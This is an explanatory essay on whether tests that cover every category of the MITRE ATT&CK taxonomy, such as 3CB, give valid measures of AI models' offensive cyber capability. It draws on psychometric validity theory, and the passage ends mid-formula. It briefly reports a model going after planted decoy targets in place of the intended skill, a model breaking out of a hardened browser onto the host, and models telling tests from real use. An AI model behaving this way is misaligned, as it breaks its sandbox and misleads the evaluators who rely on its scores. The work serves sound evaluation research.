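# Whether covering a threat taxonomy makes dangerous capability evaluations valid

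## Threat taxonomies, test plans and the claims drawn from scores

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI companies and government institutes run these evaluations, usually before a model's release. One way to build an evaluation is to start from a threat taxonomy, an organised list of ways to do harm, and write one or a few tasks for each category. The best-known taxonomy for cyberattacks is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. 3CB, a set of hacking challenges from 2024, takes its categories from ATT&CK.

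Suppose a test has 14 tasks, one for each of 14 categories of attack, and a model passes 11 of them. The score is 79%, and the test's coverage, meaning the share of categories with at least one task, is 100%. The tester knows that the model solved 11 particular problems, but it is less clear whether the model would solve other problems of the same kinds, whether 79% describes its general skill at attacking computers, or whether the three failures indicate any limit to the harm it could do.

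### The decisions that rest on these tests

Companies use evaluation results to decide how to release a model, and sometimes whether to continue parts of its development. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this threshold, and it paused internal work on the model that fell short of new security requirements. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further evaluations had convinced the company that Astra did meet the threshold, and it had delayed parts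 of the model's development and release. Two days later, it released the model with extra monitoring and stronger protections against misuse, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

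Governments have also begun to attach consequences to these evaluations. Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risks, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, lists cyber offence among the risks in the accompanying code of practice. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up a classified benchmark of cyber capability. A model that passes its threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and participating developers are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The administration finalised the details of voluntary hacking tests in August, but the official who announced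 them did not immediately say which metrics the government would use, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.

Nearly all of these decisions require a judgment about the model as a whole. A regulator or release committee can do little with the fact that a model extracted a password from one particular server, unless it supports a broader conclusion about the model.

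### How ATT&CK divides up an attack

ATT&CK has three levels. A tactic is the attacker's aim at some point in an operation, a technique is a means to that aim, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of the means. In an example from MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an attacker who wants to obtain credentials (the tactic) dumps them from the operating system (the technique) by reading a protected store on Windows machines known as the Local Security Authority secrets (the sub-technique). Below these levels, ATT&CK records examples of procedures, the particular ways in which real attackers have carried out a technique, but it does not try to list every possible procedure.

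The current tactics, as MITRE describes them, include Reconnaissance (gathering information for later operations), Initial Access (getting into the network), Exfiltration (stealing data) and Impact (manipulating or destroying systems and data). ATT&CK gives them no fixed order, although they resemble the stages of a single attack, and one intrusion need not include them all. A technique can belong to more than one tactic. Scheduled Task/Job, for example, can be used both to keep a foothold in a system and to gain higher permissions. One procedure can also involve several techniques. So when a test author files a task under a single category, someone else could often have chosen a different one.

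The catalogue has grown considerably since MITRE first published it. These counts are for its main part, which covers company networks and cloud services; smaller parts cover mobile devices and industrial control systems.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public release, May 2015 | 9 | 96 | none |
| Version 15.1, 2024 | 14 | 202 | 435 |
| Version 19, April 2026 | 15 | 222 | 475 |
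| Version 20, October 2026 (current) | 15 | 227 | 479 |

The 2024 figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2024) and the current ones from the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Our imaginary test, with one task for each tactic in version 15.1, covers all 14 tactics. If each task uses one technique, the test covers 14 of 202 techniques, or about 7%. Its coverage therefore depends on whether one counts tactics or techniques.

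Coverage can also change without any change to the test. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth (hiding) and Defense Impairment (breaking the defenders' tools). If the test's one Defense Evasion task involves only hiding, the test's coverage fell that month from 14 out of 14 tactics to 14 out of 15. Tactics also differ greatly in size. Before the split, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre connected with MITRE, counted 44 techniques under Defense Evasion and 9 under Exfiltration. With one task per tactic, the Defense Evasion task therefore represents far more techniques than the Exfiltration task.

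MITRE began the ATT&CK catalogue in 2013 to help defenders detect intruders already inside a Windows network, not to serve as an examination. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) write in *MITRE ATT&CK* that it documents known adversary behaviour and is not an exhaustive list of ways to attack software. By coverage they mean a defender's ability to detect attacks, and they call it unrealistic to cover every technique, or every procedure within a technique. In their example, a defender watches for the Windows program ipconfig.exe, which shows how a machine connects to its network, and considers the technique covered. But an intruder can get the same details from a PowerShell command, which the defender will miss. People who write test tasks face the same difficulty, since a model that manages one procedure may not manage the next.

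### Blueprints and the sampling of tasks

People who write school and licensing tests call this kind of plan a blueprint. It sets the test's categories, the number of tasks in each and how much each counts toward the score. The textbook chapter *Content validity* includes a blueprint for a test that identifies preschool children who need extra help with early literacy. The blueprint divides early literacy into three areas (the alphabet, the sounds of words, and spoken language) and divides these into eight skills, with 150 items in total. Picture naming has 30 items and 20% of the weight, while blending sounds, the smallest category, has 10 items and 7%.

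If all tasks in the 14-task cyber test count equally, each tactic also accounts for about 7% of the score, but that 7% comes from a single item, whereas the literacy test uses ten items for the same share.

The categories in a licensing examination come from a job analysis, a study of what people in an occupation do. In radiography, for instance, researchers send practitioners a long list of procedures and ask how often they perform each one. The procedures that a high percentage perform go into the blueprint, which a panel of experts then reviews. A test builder who borrows ATT&CK's categories is substituting the catalogue for this study. This is reasonable in one respect, since MITRE draws mainly on public reports of real attacks. But a list of tactics leaves out how often attackers pursue each aim and how much depends on it, which a test builder would want to know when setting the weights.

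A good blueprint gives a test content validity, which means that its tasks are relevant to, and representative of, what the test is meant to measure. In the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that a tester establishes content validity by showing that the items sample the universe of all possible items the investigator cares about. The tester first defines this universe and then samples from it systematically. A spelling test is an easy case because the universe is the words on the school's list. A teacher who draws forty of them by a fair method can infer something about how a pupil would do on the rest.

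Cronbach and Meehl held that the argument works only if the tester accepts the universe of content as defining the thing to be measured. Where no universe is entirely adequate for that purpose, the tester needs other evidence about what the scores mean, which they called construct validity.

It is hard to show that a test built from ATT&CK meets either part of this account. The universe to be sampled consists of tasks, but ATT&CK supplies only categories, and nobody has a list of all the possible tasks that fall under Lateral Movement, the tactic of moving from machine to machine inside a network. A builder who writes one task for that tactic has represented the category but has not sampled it in Cronbach and Meehl's sense. The catalogued behaviour, even all of it, also may not be what people mean by offensive capability. Such a test can still have value, but calling it "representative" requires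 an argument, and full coverage is at most part of that argument.

### What a score can leave out or let in

The ability that a score is supposed to reflect is called the construct. Cronbach and Meehl described it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and expected someone with the attribute to act in a certain way, in a certain situation, with some probability. Offensive capability fits this description if we replace the person with a model. Nobody observes the capability directly, so observers use a model's successes and failures on tasks to predict what it would do against a real hospital or bank.

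The inference can go wrong in two standard ways, whose usual names come from the psychologist Samuel Messick. One is construct underrepresentation, which his *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes as the fault of a test that is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model a known software vulnerability and requires it to write a working exploit. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of a Chinese model, says in its caption to the ExploitBench results that a higher success rate indicates greater cyber capability. That may well be right as a comparison between models, and the caption also states exactly what the benchmark measures. But treating the score as a measure of a model's entire offensive capability would leave out how well it finds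 a target, moves through a network or stays hidden.

The other fault is construct-irrelevant variance, differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. Messick divided it into irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. A test can be irrelevantly easy because the material is familiar, as when a musician taking a sight-reading exam already knows the piece. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI reasonably worried about contamination, meaning that the test material might have been in the model's training data. The company built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

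Refusals are the clearest source of irrelevant difficulty. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the models into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. A tester who gave hacking tasks to the public versions of both models could therefore find that Astra, the more capable model, scored lower because it declined to try. OpenAI avoided this by reporting Astra's capability results under a special access programme for defenders. Whether refusals are irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick warned that this question is often contentious. Refusals are irrelevant to what the model could do once its safeguards had failed, but they do affect what a member of the public could get it to do today.

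### Four claims from one score

The model with 11 passes out of 14 can now serve to separate four claims that people draw from such results.

The most modest claim is that the model did this task. A record of the run is almost enough to prove it, and sometimes the task itself matters. In one expert-led assessment, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host machine, which is dangerous whatever else the model can do. Even so, someone has to check how the model got its result. When OpenAI planted decoy targets around some very hard exploit-writing tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to get at the decoys in 56% of the tests. Obtaining a hidden password that way would be little evidence of the skill the task was written to test.

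A category claim is a claim that the model can or cannot do the kind of thing described by one category. Passing the single Exfiltration task shows that the model can steal data in at least one way. Claiming without qualification that it can exfiltrate data means predicting its results on untested tasks. The reliability of that prediction depends on sampling density, which is the number of tasks in a category relative to the variety within it. A single failure has the same limitation, because the obstacle may have been specific to that task.

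The broadest claims are about offensive capability as a whole. In the system card reporting test results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic credits them with the "strongest overall cyber capabilities" of any model it has released. This claim compares them with earlier models, whereas OpenAI's threshold sets an absolute level. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits for them, or if it devises and carries out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a general goal. A total of 11 out of 14 is an awkward basis for either kind of claim, because the model could have failed any of 364 different sets of three tasks and still scored 79%. Treating these results as equivalent assumes that the categories matter equally and that strength in one makes up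 for weakness in another.

The last claim is the absence claim, that the model lacks a dangerous capability or is below a risk threshold. This claim would justify a release without special safeguards, and it is the hardest to support. OpenAI's threshold has two alternative conditions, so one well-documented success on either is enough to show that a model has reached it, while showing that a model has not reached it means ruling out both. In its statement of 7 August, the company admitted that it could no longer do this. Developers of other models have been in the same position over biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. They also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a poor score may reflect something other than a lack of ability.

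There are four main views of what a taxonomy-based test can establish. Hardly anyone disputes that a score shows how many tasks the model solved, or that a missing category is a gap. The views differ mainly over how far covering the taxonomy justifies broader conclusions from the score, first about the category, then about the model's overall capability, and finally that a dangerous capability is absent.

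## The view that covering every category makes an evaluation credible

Many tests of AI hacking skill reuse puzzles from capture-the-flag contests, in which players attack a deliberately weak system to find hidden text, the flag. The puzzles are ready-made and a computer can check the answers, but a collection of them covers only what contest authors wrote. The usual categories, such as web, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), come from contest tradition. A collection can include puzzles in every category and still leave out large parts of a real attack.

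People who hold the coverage view think a threat taxonomy solves this problem. If an independent body has already listed what attackers try to do, a test with a task for every item on the list is complete by a standard that the test's author did not invent and that anyone can look up. The clearest example is the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* by Anurin, Ng and colleagues (2024). They complained that existing assessments "often lack transparency and a comprehensive focus on offensive capabilities". They compared several frameworks, including the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an attack into seven stages, and chose ATT&CK because they considered it the most widely adopted and comprehensive.

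Offensive cyber operations are a large subject, which is a good reason to want such a list. MITRE researchers quoted in SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats* call them "vast, extremely interdisciplinary, non-static". Someone who has spent ten years breaking into websites will probably write good website tasks, but may never think of testing whether a model can keep its access to a machine after a restart. ATT&CK covers this under its Persistence tactic, so an evaluation author who works through the catalogue has to write a task for it or leave that category empty.

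3CB was also designed with policymakers in mind. A regulator cannot easily judge whether a set of forty reverse-engineering puzzles is well chosen, but can read a list of 14 attacker aims and see which ones have a task and which of those the model passed. Each pass was also meant to serve as a demonstration. 3CB gives the example of telling an official that a model had completed the same dangerous tasks that attackers used in NotPetya, the 2017 malware to which it attributes $1.8 billion in damage. None of the 15 challenges comes close to that attack, but the goal of persuading officials explains why 3CB was designed for realism as well as coverage.

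A shared list also helps people combine evidence. Aguirre, Gershovich and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyber risk that divide attacks into ATT&CK steps and estimate how AI's effect on the risk depends on its benchmark performance. Evaluation results sorted by the same steps should be easier to use in such a model than a total score from a hacking contest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also advises companies to base their threat models on established frameworks such as ATT&CK (*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, 2026).

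### How 3CB fills the categories

3CB has 15 original challenges, which Anurin and colleagues describe as covering every category of ATT&CK. They used version 15.1, which has 637 techniques and sub-techniques, so the challenges correspond to about 2% of them. In each challenge, the model types commands into a text terminal connected to one or more simulated machines, and it succeeds if it obtains the flag.

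In the Credential Access challenge, the model receives a very long log of a user's past commands. It has to find the administrator's password in the log and use it to read a protected file. In the Exfiltration challenge, the model copies a large file over a slow connection, then computes a short string from the file's contents to prove that it has the whole file. In the Initial Access challenge, which is about phishing, the simulated victim opens every emailed link, so the model only has to send one and be ready to receive the visit.

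The phishing challenge leaves out the hard part of phishing, getting a wary person to click, because of how Anurin and colleagues picked their techniques. A cybersecurity expert rated every technique in ATT&CK for its relevance and how well it would fit the format. The easiest to build needed no simulation of organisations, network traffic or human behaviour, while the hardest needed simulated people and were likely to run into legal problems. This was a sensible way to finish a first version, but it means the chosen techniques tend to be ones that work in a text terminal and involve no other person.

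Anurin and colleagues wrote all 15 challenges themselves so that models could not have memorised the solutions, and they kept four private. This is an advantage over old contest puzzles, whose solutions are often online, but it does not depend on the taxonomy. Somebody could cover the same ATT&CK tactics with old puzzles, or write new puzzles without using a taxonomy.

Anurin and colleagues tested 14 models in 80 configurations, which varied the instructions and the format in which the model had to write its commands. Each model attempted each challenge at least ten times per setting. If any attempt in any setting succeeded, they counted the model as capable of that challenge. They did this because they thought a well-funded attacker could probably find an even better way to draw out the model's ability. For the same reason, they regarded their results as a lower bound.

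This rule suits a safety test, because one success is enough to prove that a model can do something, but it makes the result depend on the number of attempts. A model with a 3% chance of success per attempt has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 99.9% chance in 228. In 3CB, the number of runs for each combination of model and challenge varied from 10 to 228, with a median of 20. Having no successes in ten attempts is therefore weaker evidence that a model can't solve a challenge than having none in 200.

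### What the 2024 models could do

Anurin and colleagues reported scores of 75% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 73% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 69% for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The paper's appendix gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet an average of 59%, which is probably its success rate across all attempts, whereas the 75% seems to count challenges it solved at least once. OpenAI's o1 models did badly, which Anurin and colleagues attributed to safety filters that hid what the models could do.

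All these models are more than two years old, so their scores provide little information about current ones. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes existing cybersecurity benchmarks as "gradually becoming saturated". The pattern of the results is still useful for judging what one task per category can show.

Performance varied a lot between challenges. A chi-squared test by Anurin and colleagues gave a statistic of 52.37 with 14 degrees of freedom. If there were no real differences, the statistic would average 14 and would reach 52 less than one time in a thousand. Models also had different strengths. On a challenge about writing a program that behaves differently when someone inspects it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded every time and GPT-4o succeeded 43% of the time. On the challenge of finding and exploiting a vulnerable service, GPT-4o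 succeeded once and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Anurin and colleagues concluded that offensive cyber skill is specific to the task.

This conclusion partly supports the coverage view, because testing only one kind of task would have missed these differences. But if skill is that specific, a second Credential Access challenge could easily have given a different result from the first, and the same is true of every other category.

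For example, the creators expected the password log challenge to be very easy because the log contained the password in plain text. Models found the password about 3% of the time, and the challenge was among the four that Anurin and colleagues withheld as the most difficult. The creators guessed that the other commands in the log distracted the models. Someone who saw only the category label might conclude that the models of 2024 were bad at obtaining credentials, when they may just have been bad at reading long logs.

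The format of the commands also affected completion rates. GPT-4o's rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when it wrote commands in XML than in JSON, two common formats for structured data. Claude 3 Opus's rate hardly changed. A tester who chose JSON would have underestimated GPT-4o on a test with the same coverage. Adding categories does not remove this construct-irrelevant variance.

### The claim to represent all skills

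Anurin and colleagues introduce 3CB as the first benchmark of its kind "designed to represent all skills relevant to the cyber offense domain". Elsewhere in the paper they are more careful, calling the challenges a sampling of the space of cyber skills and admitting that the sampling "can still be much improved". They list the missing techniques and sub-techniques as a limitation, and want others to help extend the challenges to cover all 637. They have also written that they cannot claim their results generalise to the real world, and that they expect their challenges to be toy tasks by comparison.

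"Designed to represent" is too strong a description of the released version, though it could be read as an ambition for later ones. Fifteen challenges can represent at most the list of tactics, and the paper's own table shows a gap even there. It assigns two challenges each to Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion and none to Resource Development, the tactic of acquiring accounts, tools and servers before an attack, although some of the labels are open to dispute.

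Readers of later summaries may not see these qualifications. A table in the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) gives 3CB's best result as a 73% success rate and 100% coverage, "15/15", followed by GPT-4o's name. The 100% presumably describes the set of challenges, since a model that had solved all 15 would not have scored 73%, but it looks like something GPT-4o achieved. This is a problem for the legibility argument, because a coverage figure that is easy to read can still easily be mistaken for a finding about the model.

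### Meta's and MITRE's uses of ATT&CK

Meta had used ATT&CK a year earlier for a different purpose, to measure how often models would agree to help with a cyberattack, in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023). Security professionals wrote fragments of requests and combined them into full sentences, which a language model then rewrote to make them more varied. This produced 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten ATT&CK categories. The tested model answered each request three times, and a second set of models judged whether the answers would help an attacker. The researchers checked 465 answers by hand and found that 94% of those the judges had flagged would help an attacker, and that the judges had flagged 84% of all the helpful answers.

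On average the models complied with just over half of the requests. They refused most often when asked for help with hiding on a system or running malicious code, and less often when asked to scan or survey a network, which an honest administrator might also want to do. Dividing the requests into categories of 100 each let the researchers see that refusals depended on how plausible an innocent purpose was.

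But this measures willingness rather than skill. Bhatt and colleagues did not check whether a model's suggestions would fit together into a working attack, and each request was a single question with no follow-up. They also write of "all ATT&CK categories", but the ten that *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, lists for CyberSecEval leave out Resource Development, Initial Access, Credential Access and Impact. Meta's later versions added other kinds of test. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) includes simulated phishing conversations and a study of how much a model speeds up human attackers, neither of which simply covers more ATT&CK categories.

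MITRE does not treat one task per tactic as enough either. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes MITRE's evaluation framework, which grew out of dissatisfaction with existing tests. Marissa Dotter told Infosecurity Magazine (*MITRE*) that most cyber benchmarks for language models were "one-off tests" or concentrated on specific tasks such as contest puzzles. The conference talk *What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne, 2024) classified every test by the area of offensive capability, the way an attacker would use the model, and the amount of reasoning required. ATT&CK can help with the first, but a test builder has to settle the other two separately.

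OCCULT's first three tests show why that matters. One is a multiple-choice exam based on attack scenarios. A single scenario, about taking control of a company's network, covers all 14 tactics and 46 techniques and sub-techniques, and the speakers reported that 70% of answers on it were correct. They could also break the result down by technique, with good scores on scheduled tasks and poor ones on password guessing. Another test requires the model to extract information useful to an attacker from data about a company's users and computers. The third puts the model in a simulated network with more than 60 possible actions, and one exercise counts how many actions the model needs to get from one machine to another.

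The multiple-choice scenario covers at least as much as 3CB, but a model can pass it without typing a command. DeepSeek-R1 answered over 90% of the questions in MITRE's multiple-choice benchmarks correctly in February 2025, which was good evidence that it knew a lot about attacks but much weaker evidence that it could carry one out. Two tests can therefore cover every tactic and still support quite different claims, depending on whether the model answers questions, agrees to requests or performs the tasks.

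### Taxonomy-based tests in 2025 and 2026

Test builders have continued to rely on ATT&CK. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), a study of language models in penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), used ATT&CK to help choose its tactics and states that this "ensures that we capture both breadth" and depth. The choice of tactics does provide breadth, but depth depends on how difficult the individual tasks are, and ATT&CK does not grade its techniques by difficulty.

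Unlike 3CB, *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests only one tactic, Persistence. It has 203 tasks in seven categories, which include 46 families of mechanisms, while 3CB has one challenge for the same tactic. The model starts with limited access to a system that is already compromised, so a model that can't break in can still show whether it can keep its access. Although *CyberPersistBench* covers only one of 14 or 15 tactics, it is a much better test than 3CB of whether a model can keep a foothold in a network.

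"Coverage" can also mean a model's success on a test rather than the range of tasks in it. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tests models on a practice network that runs Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users and computers. Its "technique coverage" is the share of 14 planted categories of technique for which a model's run produced confirmed results. The categories include weaknesses specific to Active Directory, so they are not the same as ATT&CK's 14 tactics. Three Claude Opus models reached between 21% and 54% when they worked directly from a prompt. All three came close to 100% with a harness, which is software that organises a model's work and supplies specialised tools. Comparing coverage figures between papers therefore requires checking whether each figure describes the tasks in the test or the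 model's success on them.

Other researchers use the taxonomy mainly to find gaps in existing benchmarks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that current benchmarks omit critical steps, such as combining several exploits and controlling compromised machines remotely, and proposes building new ones from ATT&CK and the Cyber Kill Chain. 3CB included a remote-control challenge in 2024, so the criticism does not apply to every benchmark. When test builders publish their categories, readers can check this kind of criticism in a few minutes.

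### Visible gaps and favourite problems

Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues did this check for six tests in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*. For five, they used the techniques or tactics that the tests' creators had specified, and for the sixth, MHBench, they worked out the categories from its description. They then calculated the share of each test's tasks in each of the 14 tactics. The counts below come from their percentages, so a tactic whose share rounds to zero counts as missing.

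| Test | Tactics represented, out of 14 | Largest share for a single tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 3CB | 13 | 13% |
| AutoAttacker | 11 | 17% |
| MHBench | 10 | 21% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 10 | 23% |
| AI-Pentest-Benchmark | 6 | 47% |
| GoAD | 4 | 40% |

These figures are the best evidence for the coverage view. Nearly half of AI-Pentest-Benchmark's tasks are about reconnaissance, and none are about keeping access or moving between machines. NYU CTF Bench, a large collection of contest puzzles, has no tasks on moving between machines either. Missotten and colleagues complain that researchers select contest challenges by "opaque, inconsistent criteria", and without a common list of categories, readers would have trouble noticing the uneven coverage that results. 3CB, the only one of the six benchmarks that explicitly aims to cover every category, has the broadest and most even coverage. The same comparison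 shows that 3CB lacks a Resource Development challenge, so adopting a public standard can hurt a benchmark's credibility as well as help it.

Missotten and colleagues call a mapping of this kind the minimum requirement for comparing benchmarks. They do not think it makes a benchmark good, because the individual tasks may be too simple or unrealistic, and a list of tactics does not show whether the tasks depend on one another as the steps of a real attack do. Missotten and colleagues rate MHBench as conceptually the strongest of the six, although it covers three fewer tactics than 3CB. MHBench has networks of 25 to 50 machines, while 3CB has about one target machine per challenge.

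A fixed list of categories also limits what a test's author can do. An expert in reconnaissance who commits to covering all the tactics cannot produce a test that is half reconnaissance, and if a company drops a category in which its model looks dangerous, outsiders can see the gap and ask about it. The list limits the author less within each category, where the author still chooses the technique and the difficulty of the task. For example, 3CB's phishing victim clicks on everything, but the task counts as covering Initial Access just as fully as one with a suspicious victim would.

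## The view that coverage is one part of a larger validity argument

People who hold the validity-argument view want a test to cover its subject, but they regard coverage as a fact about the tasks. The decision to release a model depends on a conclusion about the model, and that conclusion also needs other kinds of evidence.

The best-known version of this view comes from Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. He held that validity is a property of what a score means, not of the test itself, because a score depends on the tasks, who takes the test and the conditions. On this view, we can judge whether 3CB is valid only after naming the conclusion we want to draw from it. Its results might support the conclusion that one model solves more of these problems than another, but fail to support the conclusion that the first model could not help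 a criminal.

Textbooks traditionally separated content validity, criterion validity (agreement with a real outcome or an established measure) and construct validity, as if a developer could choose one and ignore the others. Messick treated all the evidence as evidence about what the score means, and sorted it into six aspects. A developer who lacks evidence on one aspect has to explain why the conclusion holds without it.

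### Six kinds of evidence for one claim

Suppose an evaluator says that a model has high offensive capability because it passed 11 of 14 tasks, one for each tactic in ATT&CK.

Coverage belongs to the content aspect of validity, which concerns whether the tasks are relevant to attacking computers and representative of it. The evaluator therefore first has to decide what counts as attacking computers. For example, a common way into a company is to talk a help-desk worker into resetting a password. An evaluator who leaves out such tasks can still make a claim about offensive capability, but a narrower one than most readers will assume.

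The substantive aspect concerns how the test-taker got the answer. Messick wanted evidence that people used the intended skill during the test, in addition to an expert's judgment that the task requires it. Psychologists collect this evidence by asking people to think aloud or by tracking their eye movements. Someone evaluating an AI model can read the log of every command it typed. A model can pass the Privilege Escalation task without gaining any privileges if it finds the flag by searching the whole disk for text that looks like one.

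Validity also depends on the scoring rule, which Messick discussed as the structural aspect. A test should combine results the way the underlying abilities combine. He noted that a total score on an algebra placement test lets a student make up for weakness in one skill with strength in another, and that an earlier analysis of such a test had not examined this. A total of 11 out of 14 likewise lets strength in one category make up for weakness in another. That may be a poor fit for an attack in which a model can't use its skill at stealing data unless it first gets into the network, which is one reason to consider other rules for combining categories.

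Generalizability is about whether the result would hold for other tasks, on other occasions and with other scorers. Test conditions can affect results a great deal, as command format did for GPT-4o on 3CB. The usual evidence that a result would hold for other tasks is a correlation between the tasks in the test and further tasks of the same kind. A test with one task per category can't provide this evidence within a category, because there is no second task to compare with the first.

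The external aspect concerns how scores relate to other measures. If the 14-task score reflects offensive capability, it should correlate more strongly with scores on other hacking tests than with scores on tests of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks of the same capability did. Sometimes a shared format affected how similarly benchmarks ranked the models more than a shared subject did. One version of BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

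Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark that requires more than one exchange with the model, so their study contains nothing like a hacking challenge. It is still a good reason not to trust labels, because if a whole benchmark can measure something other than what its name suggests, so can a single task labeled Lateral Movement.

Finally, Messick treated the consequences of using a score as evidence about its validity. He was mainly concerned about people who receive unfairly low scores because a test leaves out something they can do or includes an irrelevant obstacle. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the same faults put the public at risk, while the developer may benefit from a misleadingly low score because it can release the model with fewer restrictions. But Messick did not think that every bad outcome makes a test invalid. If a developer made a reckless decision despite an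 accurate score, he would have called that a policy problem.

### Representative tasks, important tasks and realistic tasks

Messick insisted that tasks be representative as well as relevant. Every task in 3CB is relevant because it involves something that real attackers do. But the method used to choose techniques skewed the set toward what an attacker can do alone at a keyboard, and nobody would notice this by inspecting the tasks one at a time.

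He also pointed out that "representative" has two meanings. It can describe how well a set of tasks reflects the range of situations in the field, or how well a single task reproduces a real activity, as a flight simulator reproduces flying. The 3CB phishing challenge makes the test more representative in the first sense by adding to its coverage of Initial Access, but it reproduces real phishing poorly. A coverage figure roughly measures the first kind of representativeness and doesn't measure the second at all.

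A representative test should give more room to the more important parts of its subject. Messick saw that importance can mean either what people in the field do or what distinguishes experts from everyone else, and he expected these two meanings to favour different tasks. A test based on the everyday work of ordinary cybercriminals would probably give a lot of weight to sending phishing emails and trying stolen passwords. One based on expertise would give more weight to finding unknown flaws or staying hidden in a well-defended network, which few attackers can do.

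Which blueprint is better depends on the claim being tested. The first suits claims about whether a model would let common criminals do more of what they already do. The second suits claims about OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems and new kinds of attack. A test with one task per tactic follows neither blueprint, because its weighting depends on how MITRE happened to divide its catalogue.

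Realistic performance tasks also take a long time, so a tester who examines each one in depth can use fewer of them. Messick thought that test designers had to balance depth against the number of tasks carefully. Suppose a team has 140 hours to build a test. It could spend ten hours on each of 14 small challenges, or seventy hours on each of two simulated company networks. The small challenges would provide a little evidence about every tactic. The simulated networks would show whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end, but only on two networks, both of which might be unusual.

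Many people call this a trade-off between validity and reliability, but Messick preferred to call it a trade-off between describing a complex performance accurately and being able to draw broader conclusions from it. His description fits the difference between 3CB, which covers more tactics, and MHBench, which has much larger networks. More money would reduce the trade-off but would not remove it, since someone still has to build each realistic network and check that it works.

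### What a panel of experts can establish

Content evidence comes mostly from expert judgment. *Validity evidence based on test content* (Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, 2014) divides this evidence into four elements. The first is domain definition, a detailed statement of what the test measures and what it leaves out. The second, domain representation, is how fully the tasks reflect that definition. The third, domain relevance, is whether each task belongs in the test. The fourth, the appropriateness of the development process, includes outside reviews, trial runs and a good reason for the chosen format.

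Sireci and Faulkner-Bond acknowledge that theorists such as Messick object to the term "content validity" on the grounds that validity concerns scores, not content. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond keep the term because practitioners understand it, and they think the dispute is mostly about names.

ATT&CK gives builders of cyber tests a good start on the first element but much less help with the others. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond recommend a panel of at least ten subject experts trained in the rating task. For 3CB, a single expert rated the techniques. A technique that looks suitable on a list can also still make a poor task.

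One common exercise that would be particularly useful here is to give experts the tasks without their category labels and ask them to decide where each one belongs. A usual rule is that a task fits its category if at least seven out of ten experts put it there. In an invented example of a mathematics test, at least 70% of the panel agrees with the author on 88% to 94% of the items, depending on the area of mathematics, but the whole panel agrees on only 49% to 72%. ATT&CK allows a technique to belong to several tactics, so a panel would probably disagree about some hacking tasks too. If the builder published the disagreements, readers could see how much a coverage figure depends on how one person sorted the tasks.

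The psychologist C. H. Lawshe devised a different measure in 1975, the content validity ratio. Each expert says whether an item is essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If *N* is the number of experts and *n* is the number who call the item essential, the ratio is

(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2).

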